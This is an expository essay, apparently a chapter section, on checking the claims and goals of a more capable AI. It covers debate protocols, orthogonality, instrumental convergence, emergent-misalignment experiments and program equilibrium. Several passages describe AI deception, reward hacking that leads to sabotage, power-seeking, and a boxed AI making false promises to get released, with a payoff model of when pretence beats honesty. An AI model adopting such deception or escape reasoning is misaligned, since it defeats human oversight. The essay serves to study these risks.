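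This happened with one of the most important AI proofs of 2026, OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The committee of physicists who reviewed the proof reports in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross et al., 2026) that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

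Checking a statement usually takes far less work than checking its proof. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes nearly two million lines of Lean and calls reading them all unrealistic, but its authors still had to check the definitions and the theorem's statement themselves. Settling the statement before the prover starts work is safest. In one project described in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), two reviewers approve each statement before anyone writes the proof.

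### Debate

Most questions that people would like to ask a superintelligence can't be stated formally. Whether a contract protects a tenant, for example, depends on human judgement, which nobody can write down as a formula. The sum-check protocol doesn't work for such questions, because the verifier has to evaluate the formula at points such as x = 10, and nobody can judge a guest list on which Ann appears ten times. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that may consult a black box, such as a human judge.

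Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed adding a second prover. In *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems give their answers and take turns making statements, and a human decides which one wins. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

"AI Safety via Debate" supports debate between two AIs with an argument from complexity theory. A judge limited to polynomial time can answer questions in P alone, and questions in NP when given a certificate by one prover. Each further turn allows a reply to the last statement. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question and both sides play perfectly, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE.

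One of their examples is counting primes. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169. She then has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers must be wrong, and Bob points to it. They keep halving the range, and after about ten steps they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. For the primes below 2^100, they would need about 100 steps.

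Bob can do this only if he knows which half is false, and finding out may take an enormous amount of computing for large ranges. The 2018 result assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only".

In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues replaced this assumption with the requirement that the debaters be able to write out an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. In the simplest version of doubly efficient debate, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge examines that step. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the reasoning is. But an AI that recognises a good contract because it has seen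 a million others may not have such an argument.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debates that explore only part of a long argument can fail in a known way. Between 1876 and 1903, anyone who had read Lucas's proof knew that 2^67 − 1 was not prime, but nobody knew its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater had said that it was prime, divided the possible factors into ten ranges, and claimed that no range contained an actual factor. An honest opponent would have known that at least one of the ten claims was false, but not which. If the opponent had picked one to challenge at random, it would probably have been true, and the dishonest debater would have won.

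In this case the opponent could refer the judge to Lucas's proof. Often there is no such proof, and an honest argument may be just as long and complicated as a dishonest one. A lie can therefore be easier to tell than to refute, even when both debaters know it is a lie. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that this problem arose naturally in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

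Their prover-estimator protocol doesn't require Bob to find the false step. Instead, he gives each of Alice's claims a probability. Alice scores by choosing a claim and correctly saying whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can treat the factor as equally likely to be in any of the ten ranges, which gives each claim that a range is empty a probability of 0.9. If Alice says this is too low, she gains 0.1 when the range is empty and loses 0.9 when it isn't. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so on average she gains

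0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can limit a dishonest prover's gains in this way without using much more computation than the prover.

An honest prover is sure to do well only if it can answer every question its argument raises and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority will still favour the drug unless at least a quarter of those studies are wrong, so this argument is fairly stable. A proof with a thousand steps is unstable because one wrong step invalidates it. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the proof is certain to contain an error. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Debaters could use Lean to check a formal proof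 instead, but they have no such checker for a long legal argument in which every clause matters.

The protocol also requires a lot of computation. The estimator's work grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each stage, so ten claims multiply the work by about a billion. The original version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three additional co-authors found and corrected.

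Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that debate's assumptions are realistic, because the two AI systems may not be equally able and perhaps neither has a reason to be truthful. Their paper *How to Avoid Debate* shows that one AI system, the prover, is enough if the conclusion would stay the same even with a small fraction of the human judgements wrong. Suppose an AI sorts 100,000 letters and concludes that most are complaints, by a margin large enough that the conclusion would hold even if 1% of the labels were wrong. If more than 1% are wrong, a person who checks 500 letters at random has a better than 99% chance of finding a wrong label. But if the question is whether any letter contains a threat, one wrong label could change the answer, so the person would have to read every letter. For much the same reason, no single-prover method can work for every computation that relies on human judgement,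 as Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved.

Two of the four protocols in the paper protect the verifier from a prover with unlimited computing power. The other two assume that the prover can't break certain codes, so an AI able to break those codes might convince the verifier of a false answer.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

In many debate experiments, the debaters can read a story that the judge can't. Debate can help there because the debaters quote the relevant passages, but the judge lacks information rather than ability. Even so, early results were mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) cites a 2022 experiment in which debate didn't improve judges' accuracy and a 2023 experiment in which it did. Mathematics, coding and logic are a better test of a cognitive gap, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*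 (2026) notes that earlier work found debate had a smaller advantage over a single AI adviser in those subjects.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. A gain this large would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. Hearing one expert argue for one answer didn't produce a comparable gain. When the experimenters combined several people's judgments by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, which is encouraging but still leaves the groups wrong about a third of the time. When weaker language models acted as judges, debate made little difference in most settings and sometimes lowered their accuracy.

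*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested a weakened AI judge in a different setting, where the judge's decisions trained the stronger model. The judge was most accurate when it saw an answer, a criticism and a reply, and least accurate when it saw only the answer. With the reply, the weakened judge was almost as accurate as a normal judge that saw only the answer and the criticism.

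### Questions that a verifier can't check

Checking works when the question is precise, the prover can break the evidence into steps small enough for the verifier to judge, and the verifier has randomness or records that the prover can't control. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else of the image. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters chose which pixels to reveal but couldn't change them. A judge learns nothing useful from a debate about how a coin landed if nobody can see the coin.

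A forecast may meet none of these conditions. Suppose an AI predicts that a trade agreement will make a region more stable over the next fifty years. When the fifty years are up, people could disagree about whether the region had become more stable. The AI may have based the forecast on faint patterns in thousands of past agreements, which it can't turn into steps that a person could judge. The records needed to check the forecast don't exist yet, and the AI may influence the events they describe. Forecasts of tomorrow's rain are much easier to check, because after a few hundred days people can compare them with the weather, but a good record on rain is weak evidence that the AI is right about a trade agreement.

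Value judgements raise different problems. If a city asks an AI whether a hospital or a concert hall is the better use of its money, residents may agree on every fact and still disagree about what "better" means. No sequence of small factual steps will settle that disagreement. The city could ask residents for their opinions after they hear the AI's case, but a persuasive AI might have changed those opinions, so they wouldn't be an independent check. Which project would win a referendum is a precise question, but answering it wouldn't settle which project is better.

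Claims about intentions can be just as hard to check. Suppose an AI promises to act in people's interests once it runs the electricity grid. To check how often a fixed program gives harmful answers to a fixed list of questions, a tester could choose 300 of them at random and have a 95% chance of catching a program that fails on 1% of the list. But nobody can draw a random sample of the situations the AI will face once it has control, and people can't agree in advance on what their interests would require in each. The AI also produces most of the evidence about its intentions, through what it says and does while people are watching. A more capable AI could be better at producing convincing evidence, whether or not its promise is sincere.

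## Applying the questions to goals

If people can't rely on what a more capable AI tells them about its goals, they might hope to infer those goals from its intelligence. Some expect a mind far more intelligent than ours to be good, and others expect it to abandon the goals its makers gave it. The usual reply to both is the orthogonality thesis, but people use that name for several claims that need different evidence.

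### Possible, no harder, likely

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, so a brilliant planner could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. He adds in a footnote that such combinations are logically possible but not necessarily easy to build.

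Armstrong points out in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't act on it. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complex to use, and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

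Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* adds the stronger claim that such an agent is no harder to design than its goal requires. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. According to the strong claim, a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason about them at least as well, without odd gaps in its understanding.

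Neither claim establishes which goals an AI is likely to have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that readers often confuse what is possible with what is likely. In one small poll for the essay, 14 of 16 people answered that the orthogonality thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. When the wording was changed, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible.

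| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | For almost any goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist | A large class of goals that no highly intelligent agent could have |
| No harder | Such an agent is no harder to design than its goal makes necessary | Goals that handicap an agent for some other reason |
| Likely | The AI that people build will probably have goals they did not want | Evidence that the methods people use reliably produce the goals they want |

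### A planner that accepts any goal

The best argument for the first version is a design in which a planner predicts the results of each action, scores them with a utility function, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. This procedure is the same whichever utility function the programmer supplies, just as a navigation app can use one map to find either the fastest route or the one with the fewest hills.

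AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter defined, works this way with any reward signal. Nobody can build AIXI, so Armstrong also considers an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. A much simpler program could ask the oracle what each available action would lead to and take the one that would produce the most paperclips. Together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why nobody could build the oracle, or why its answers would stop being accurate once someone used them to make paperclips.

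A cognitive gap doesn't weaken this argument. The claim that every superintelligence will be kind covers all possible designs, so a single counterexample refutes it, even one that humans thought of.

The argument also supports the second version, but only for systems whose goal is a separate part that the planner can use to score results. Nobody knows how to write such a part for human welfare. Companies also don't make language models by writing down a utility function, since training shapes a model's knowledge and aims together.

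The argument gives no evidence on the third version. In a comment on Armstrong's *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012), Wei Dai imagined that the only practical ways to make a superintelligence might be to evolve one or to let uploaded human minds improve themselves. Either method might severely limit the goals it could have, even if other goals were possible in theory.

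### Would a greater mind discover what is right?

The most hopeful argument from a cognitive gap relies on moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. Mathematicians from different cultures agree about prime numbers because they are studying the same facts. If moral facts are like mathematical ones, a smarter agent should be better than we are at discovering them, and would learn that turning people into paperclips is wrong. *Against Coercion* (2026) concludes that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to.

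The "superwisdom" thesis is an argument from self-improvement with a similar conclusion. It holds that an AI that rewrites itself must be a good judge of value, because it has to tell good changes from bad ones. The AI would almost certainly apply that judgement to its goals as well as its algorithms, and would soon see that making huge numbers of paperclips serves no purpose.

But the AI could judge each change by whether it leads to more paperclips. That standard lets it choose between algorithms and never gives it a reason against making paperclips. Yudkowsky compares the AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer would refuse to become kind because a kind machine would make fewer paperclips.

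Even an AI that knew every moral fact might not care about them. A historian can learn what a medieval guild required of its members without feeling any obligation to obey. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. A realist can answer that morality is different, because nobody who fully understood that torture is wrong could be indifferent to it. People sometimes change their lives because of a moral argument, but this is only weak evidence for the realist, since most of those people already wanted to do the right thing.

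Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Moral beliefs might move an agent but not enough to outweigh its other desires, or full moral understanding might require something besides skill at planning. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. Yudkowsky argues that refusing to call such a planner intelligent wouldn't make it less powerful.

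The realist argument therefore works only if moral facts exist, a greater mind would discover them, and the discovery would override that mind's other goals. Someone who thinks the first is 60% likely, the second 90% likely given the first, and the third 30% likely given both should give the whole argument about a 16% chance of being right. Even if the argument is right, the result might not be good for us. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, note that there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though they don't advocate it.

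In a 2012 post, Armstrong also argues that if every superintelligence comes to follow the true morality, its makers can't prevent this and so can't control it. A hospital that asked one to cure cancer couldn't rely on it to continue if it decided something else mattered more. As a reader replied, many people who expect this convergence would welcome it, and *Against Coercion* presents it as the opposite of trying to control AI. Armstrong's argument is a problem only for people who expect a superintelligence to become moral on its own and also expect to direct it.

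Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* gives a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on moral realism. In a well-known story, programmers tell a superintelligence to make people happy, and it forces everyone onto a dopamine drip. Loosemore finds it incoherent that a machine could be clever enough to be unstoppable and still think this was benevolent. Loosemore thinks a real superintelligence would probably detect the fault in its design and correct it.

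The machine would surely know what its makers had meant, but it could still act otherwise, just as a tax adviser can use a loophole while knowing what the law was meant to do. Its behavior depends on whether it aims at its makers' intentions or at whatever their code rewards. Loosemore is right that designers can make an AI check its plans with them. The story also looks dated in one respect, since *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites evidence that language models understand morality well, which makes them much less likely to exploit a badly stated goal.

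### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon object to the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, which includes the human ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal.

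A program that considers only chess moves is no threat to anyone. In the frightening scenario, the program realises that it would win more often if it controlled the electricity supply and nobody could turn it off. To realise this, it has to think about the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do that could not also consider whether winning at chess is worth so much.

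Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the machine could ask whether to keep its goal, but would need some standard to answer by. Its only standard is winning at chess, and by that standard it should keep its goal. Its thoughts about electricity serve the same goal, so it can be dangerous with instrumental intelligence alone.

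Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose a stronger AI threatens to destroy a paperclip maximizer and every paperclip it can find, but offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximizer agrees to care about ecosystems instead. The maximizer would change its goal, because that leads to more paperclips.

This reply works for an agent with one definite final goal, which people don't seem to have. A man who has spent his life collecting stamps may wonder whether it was worthwhile, and consider his friendships and curiosity as well as his stamps. Häggström suggests that people change their goals because they are unclear about their final goals. An AI that learned from human writing might be equally unclear, and reflection might then change its goals, for better or worse. Whether Müller and Cannon are right about a particular AI therefore depends more on how people built it than on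 how intelligent it is.

### Intelligence as the only goal

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π has a reason to stay switched on, to stop people from changing its goal, and to acquire more computers. Even a modest final goal may not limit how many resources an agent uses. In Bostrom's example, an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep using more resources to check that there really were 32.

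The philosopher Nick Land thinks these intermediate goals are the only final goals that matter. He argues that nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating something useful, and that intelligence is the most useful thing. He expects an AI that devotes itself to becoming more intelligent to outcompete one that has to serve some other purpose, so the arbitrary goals that people give to machines will disappear.

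Competition could have this effect. Suppose two AI systems start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a little on paperclips and grows by 9.5%. After a century the first has about 1.6 times the resources of the second, and after a thousand years about 95 times.

However, the second AI could also reinvest everything for a thousand years and make its paperclips afterwards. It has as much reason as its rival to become more intelligent, as long as this eventually produces more paperclips. Land's argument therefore requires a competition that never ends and that the competitors never agree to limit. More intelligence is also not always useful. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

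### When goals and beliefs don't separate

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the obliqueness thesis as an alternative to both convergence and the strong version of orthogonality. On this view, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones.

One of Taylor's reasons is that people state goals in terms of what they believe exists. For example, a medieval doctor who wants to keep every patient's four humours in balance would learn from modern medicine that humours don't exist. The doctor might then aim for health, long life, or whatever makes patients feel balanced, but the old goal doesn't determine which of these should replace it. Similarly, a superintelligence might find that "paperclip" or "person" is as poor a concept as "humour".

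Another reason is that the same choices can come from different combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance of rain. An umbrella would be worth 10 to her if it rained and −1 if it didn't. Bob thinks the chance is 50%, and the corresponding values for him are 4 and −1.6. The expected value of taking an umbrella is

Ann: 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

Bob: 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.2

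If all their other values differ in the same proportions, they will make the same decision whenever the result depends on the rain. Someone who watches only their decisions can't tell whether Ann cares more about staying dry or Bob is more pessimistic about the weather. We could offer them bets on rain, but to interpret the bets we would have to assume money is worth as much to them on wet days as on dry ones.

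None of this refutes the first version of the orthogonality thesis. An engineer can open the navigation app's code and find the map in one place and the destination in another, even if a passenger couldn't tell them apart. But Taylor gives good reasons to doubt the second version, and to doubt that every mind has a part that holds its goals and stays the same while it learns. That is a modelling assumption, and it may well hold only for some kinds of mind. If it is wrong, people who want to give an AI human values will also have to decide how those values should change as the AI's concepts do. Taylor doesn't infer that a superintelligence would be good.

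### Three ways to predict a superintelligence's goals

Bostrom argues that people may still be able to predict a superintelligence's goals, and describes three ways to do it.

The first relies on the designers' competence. If they can give a system a stable goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. This could work even across a very large gap, because the designers may be able to set the goal before the system becomes smarter than they are. The system then has its own reasons to preserve the goal, even if they set it by mistake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that a system whose goals people would oppose also has an incentive to hide them, and a more capable system could hide them better.

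People could also predict goals from inheritance. A digital copy of a human brain might begin with that person's motives, and language models learn something of human values from human writing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence can't be separated from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Language models learned from people with such needs, though the models themselves have never needed food.

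A large gap weakens this kind of prediction the most. Bostrom warns that the copying process, or later improvements, could corrupt the inherited motives, and nobody has seen what happens to human values in a mind far beyond the human range. Inheriting human motives also wouldn't guarantee kindness. Armstrong's examples of brilliant scientists include Charles Darwin, a humanitarian, and Shirō Ishii, who directed lethal experiments on prisoners.

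The third way is to predict the intermediate goals that almost any final goal would give an agent. These predictions should be more reliable for more intelligent agents, which are better at recognising what would help them. As with Vingean uncertainty, we could expect such an agent to acquire resources without knowing how it will do so. But as the twitching robot shows, we still have to assume something about its final goal.

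*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the claim that power is useful for most goals is partly true but probably doesn't help much with prediction. Without knowing what an agent wants, we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. For example, a bank is more useful than an army for some purposes and less useful for others. The claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of almost total control, which would help with nearly any goal. A large gap might give an agent that chance, so the gap may weaken this third way least. It would be less reliable if the agent had equally capable rivals. Also, what is true of most possible goals may not be true of the goals that training tends to produce.

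### What training has done to values and abilities

Experiments on language models give some evidence about whether values and abilities change separately. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. An extended version in *Nature* (2026) reports rates as high as 50%.

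The same kind of training didn't have this effect when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code itself was not the cause. The model seems to have learned something about the character of an assistant who would secretly give people bad code.

These results count against the idea that trainers can adjust one habit without affecting anything else. But a model's values can change a great deal while it keeps many of its abilities. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on narrow sets of harmful advice, such as bad medical advice. Some gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were coherent. Coherence is a low standard of ability, but a model that had broken down would not have met it. Researchers at OpenAI reversed this kind of change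 with a few hundred good examples.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closest to separating a skill from the values that accompany it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the other bad behaviour largely disappeared.

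Other results suggest that values and ability are correlated. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences. We would expect this if intelligence led to particular values, but also if the models had learned from much the same text.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) presents its results as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. It tested language models on decisions like those that machines face in 824 works of science fiction. People approved of the models' answers 79.4% of the time, or 95.8% when the models had written rules to follow, compared with 21.2% for the fictional machines' decisions. But when the prompt encouraged bad behaviour, approval without the rules fell to 23.3%. The prompt didn't make the models less intelligent, so these results fit the thesis at least as well as they challenge it.

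All these models learned from human writing, so it isn't surprising that both their good and bad behaviour looks human. None of them was far more capable than people or had the chance to redesign itself, so the experiments give very little evidence about what a superintelligence would do if it discovered that its goals were arbitrary.

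## Applying the questions to cooperation

Even an AI with goals that people dislike might cooperate with them if that helped it reach those goals. Arguments about whether it would often start from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In this version, Ann's payoff comes first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
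|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann and Bob each earn more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. Players who expect to meet again can punish a defector next time. In a one-shot game, which they play only once, they need some other reason to cooperate. Their decisions might be correlated, or they might be able to read each other's plans.

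### Players who reason alike

In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a comparison of such players to two good students who do the same sum and "necessarily arrive at the same answer". If Bob reasons exactly as Ann does, she will get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

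Whether this is a good reason to cooperate depends on one's theory of decision. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. If Bob's choice matches Ann's with probability q, her expected payoffs are

cooperate: 3q

defect: q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

so she should cooperate if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Since Ann's choice has no effect on Bob's, she should defect, even if Bob is an exact copy of her.

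Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017. It treats a decision as the output of a calculation that may take place in more than one mind, and recommends whichever output has the best results overall. Ann and her copy are doing the same calculation, so she should cooperate.

Philosophers usually compare these theories using Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in an open box, and puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that Ann will take the closed box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because her choice can't change what is already there. The other two theories recommend taking only the closed box if the predictor is accurate enough. For a predictor that is right with probability a, this requires

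1,000,000a > 1,000,000(1 − a) + 1,000

or a above 50.05%. Soares gives this figure in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, and adds that if the predictor fills the closed box whatever Ann is going to do, she should take both.

Functional decision theory is controversial. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed a paper on it for a journal, objects to it in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and that his father followed functional decision theory when facing the same choice. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would not exist. So the theory tells him to have children, although he already exists and will be worse off. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that agents who follow theories of this type won't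 necessarily gain more resources than others. We therefore can't assume that a superintelligence will follow one just because it is intelligent.

### Programs that read each other

In the 1980s J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea in 2004 as program equilibrium, a stable outcome of a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. If Ann and Bob both submit the copy-checking program, they each get 3. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1, so he has no reason to switch.

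Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each gets at least the minimax payoff, the lowest that the others can force on them. But the copy-checking program is fragile. If Bob adds a comment to his code or rewrites it in another language, the two programs defect against each other.

Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot if its axioms are true. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, which is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two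 copies would do. All of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P. This follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose a system can prove that if P has a proof, then P is true.
2. Add "P is false" as a new axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that the original system has no proof of P.
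3. This amounts to proving that the enlarged system is consistent, because if the new axiom led to a contradiction, the original system could prove P.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must therefore be inconsistent. The new axiom leads to a contradiction, so the original system can prove P.

Now let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will cooperate itself, so P is true. The system can prove this from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P, and both programs find the proof.

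A real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that two FairBots still cooperate if the limit on the proofs they search is high enough. The result also covers many pairs of programs that work differently. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks cooperation of this kind in Lean.

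Duclaux and colleagues also solved a problem that *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) had left open. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If we swap "cooperate" and "defect" throughout, FairBot becomes CupodBot and CupodBot becomes FairBot. Every proof remains a proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. A program that trusts others by default can therefore lose even to one designed to be fair.

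FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn more. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to correct this. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and will defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposed a program that doesn't need proofs. It cooperates straight away with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates straight away and the rest copy it. If ε is 5%, this takes 19 simulations on average. A program that always defects against this one earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, compared with 3 for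 cooperating. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld showed that this program also cooperates with FairBot.

Simulation has a practical advantage over proof. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but one can still run it. But with three or more players, each simulation may start several others, and the process may never end. They solved this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that the programs agree on when to stop.

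### Why people might be left out

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences may be able to cooperate by reasoning about each other's code, which people can't reliably do. He expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

Soares gives a more detailed version. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips is locked in a box, and it offers a person half the universe to release it. Keeping this promise benefits the AI only if the person's decision depends on whether the AI will keep it. A person who looks at the code, thinks the AI has perhaps a 50% chance of being honest, and decides to take the risk would just as readily release an AI that planned to break its promise, and that AI would get twice as many paperclips.

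Soares compares such a person to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. An agent that follows functional decision theory would normally defect against the rock, because the rock will cooperate whatever the agent does. So if people can't read a superintelligence's reasoning, their cooperation can't depend on whether it cooperates, and the superintelligence gains nothing by cooperating.

The argument is right that a self-interested agent needs its partner's choice to depend on its own. But whether people can read an AI well enough depends on the people and the AI, and a large difference in ability doesn't settle it. People may also not be the only ones who can read the AI.

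### How well the weaker party must read

Suppose a person plays the one-shot game above against a more capable AI. The person correctly identifies the AI's policy with probability p and cooperates only if the AI looks like a cooperator. The AI predicts the person's choice perfectly and can adopt one of two policies.

An honest AI cooperates whenever it predicts that the person will. With probability p the person recognises it as honest, and both get 3. Otherwise the person defects, the AI foresees this and defects too, and both get 1. A pretender always defects but tries to look honest. With probability p the person sees through it, and it gets 1. Otherwise it gets 5. The AI's expected payoffs are

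honesty: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

pretence: 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Honesty pays when 1 + 2p > 5 − 4p, or when p is above 2/3.

| p | Honesty | Pretence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The size of the gap doesn't appear in this condition. An AI a thousand times as capable would face the same threshold, unless its extra ability changed p. The AI's ability to predict the person even favours honesty slightly. If it couldn't predict whether the person would recognise it, an honest AI would risk getting 0. It would then get only 3p on average, and honesty would be the better choice only if p were above 5/7.

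A person may also be better at recognising honest AIs than at detecting pretenders, or the reverse. Let h be the chance that they trust an honest AI, and f the chance that they trust a pretender. The AI then expects 1 + 2h from honesty and 1 + 4f from pretence, so honesty pays when

h > 2f

A very suspicious person who trusts 30% of honest AIs and 10% of pretenders meets this condition, but the rock doesn't, because it trusts everyone. Soares's case leads to the same condition, because an honest AI gets half the universe with probability h and a traitor gets all of it with probability f. If a traitor can produce all the evidence that an honest AI can, h equals f, and an AI does better by pretending.

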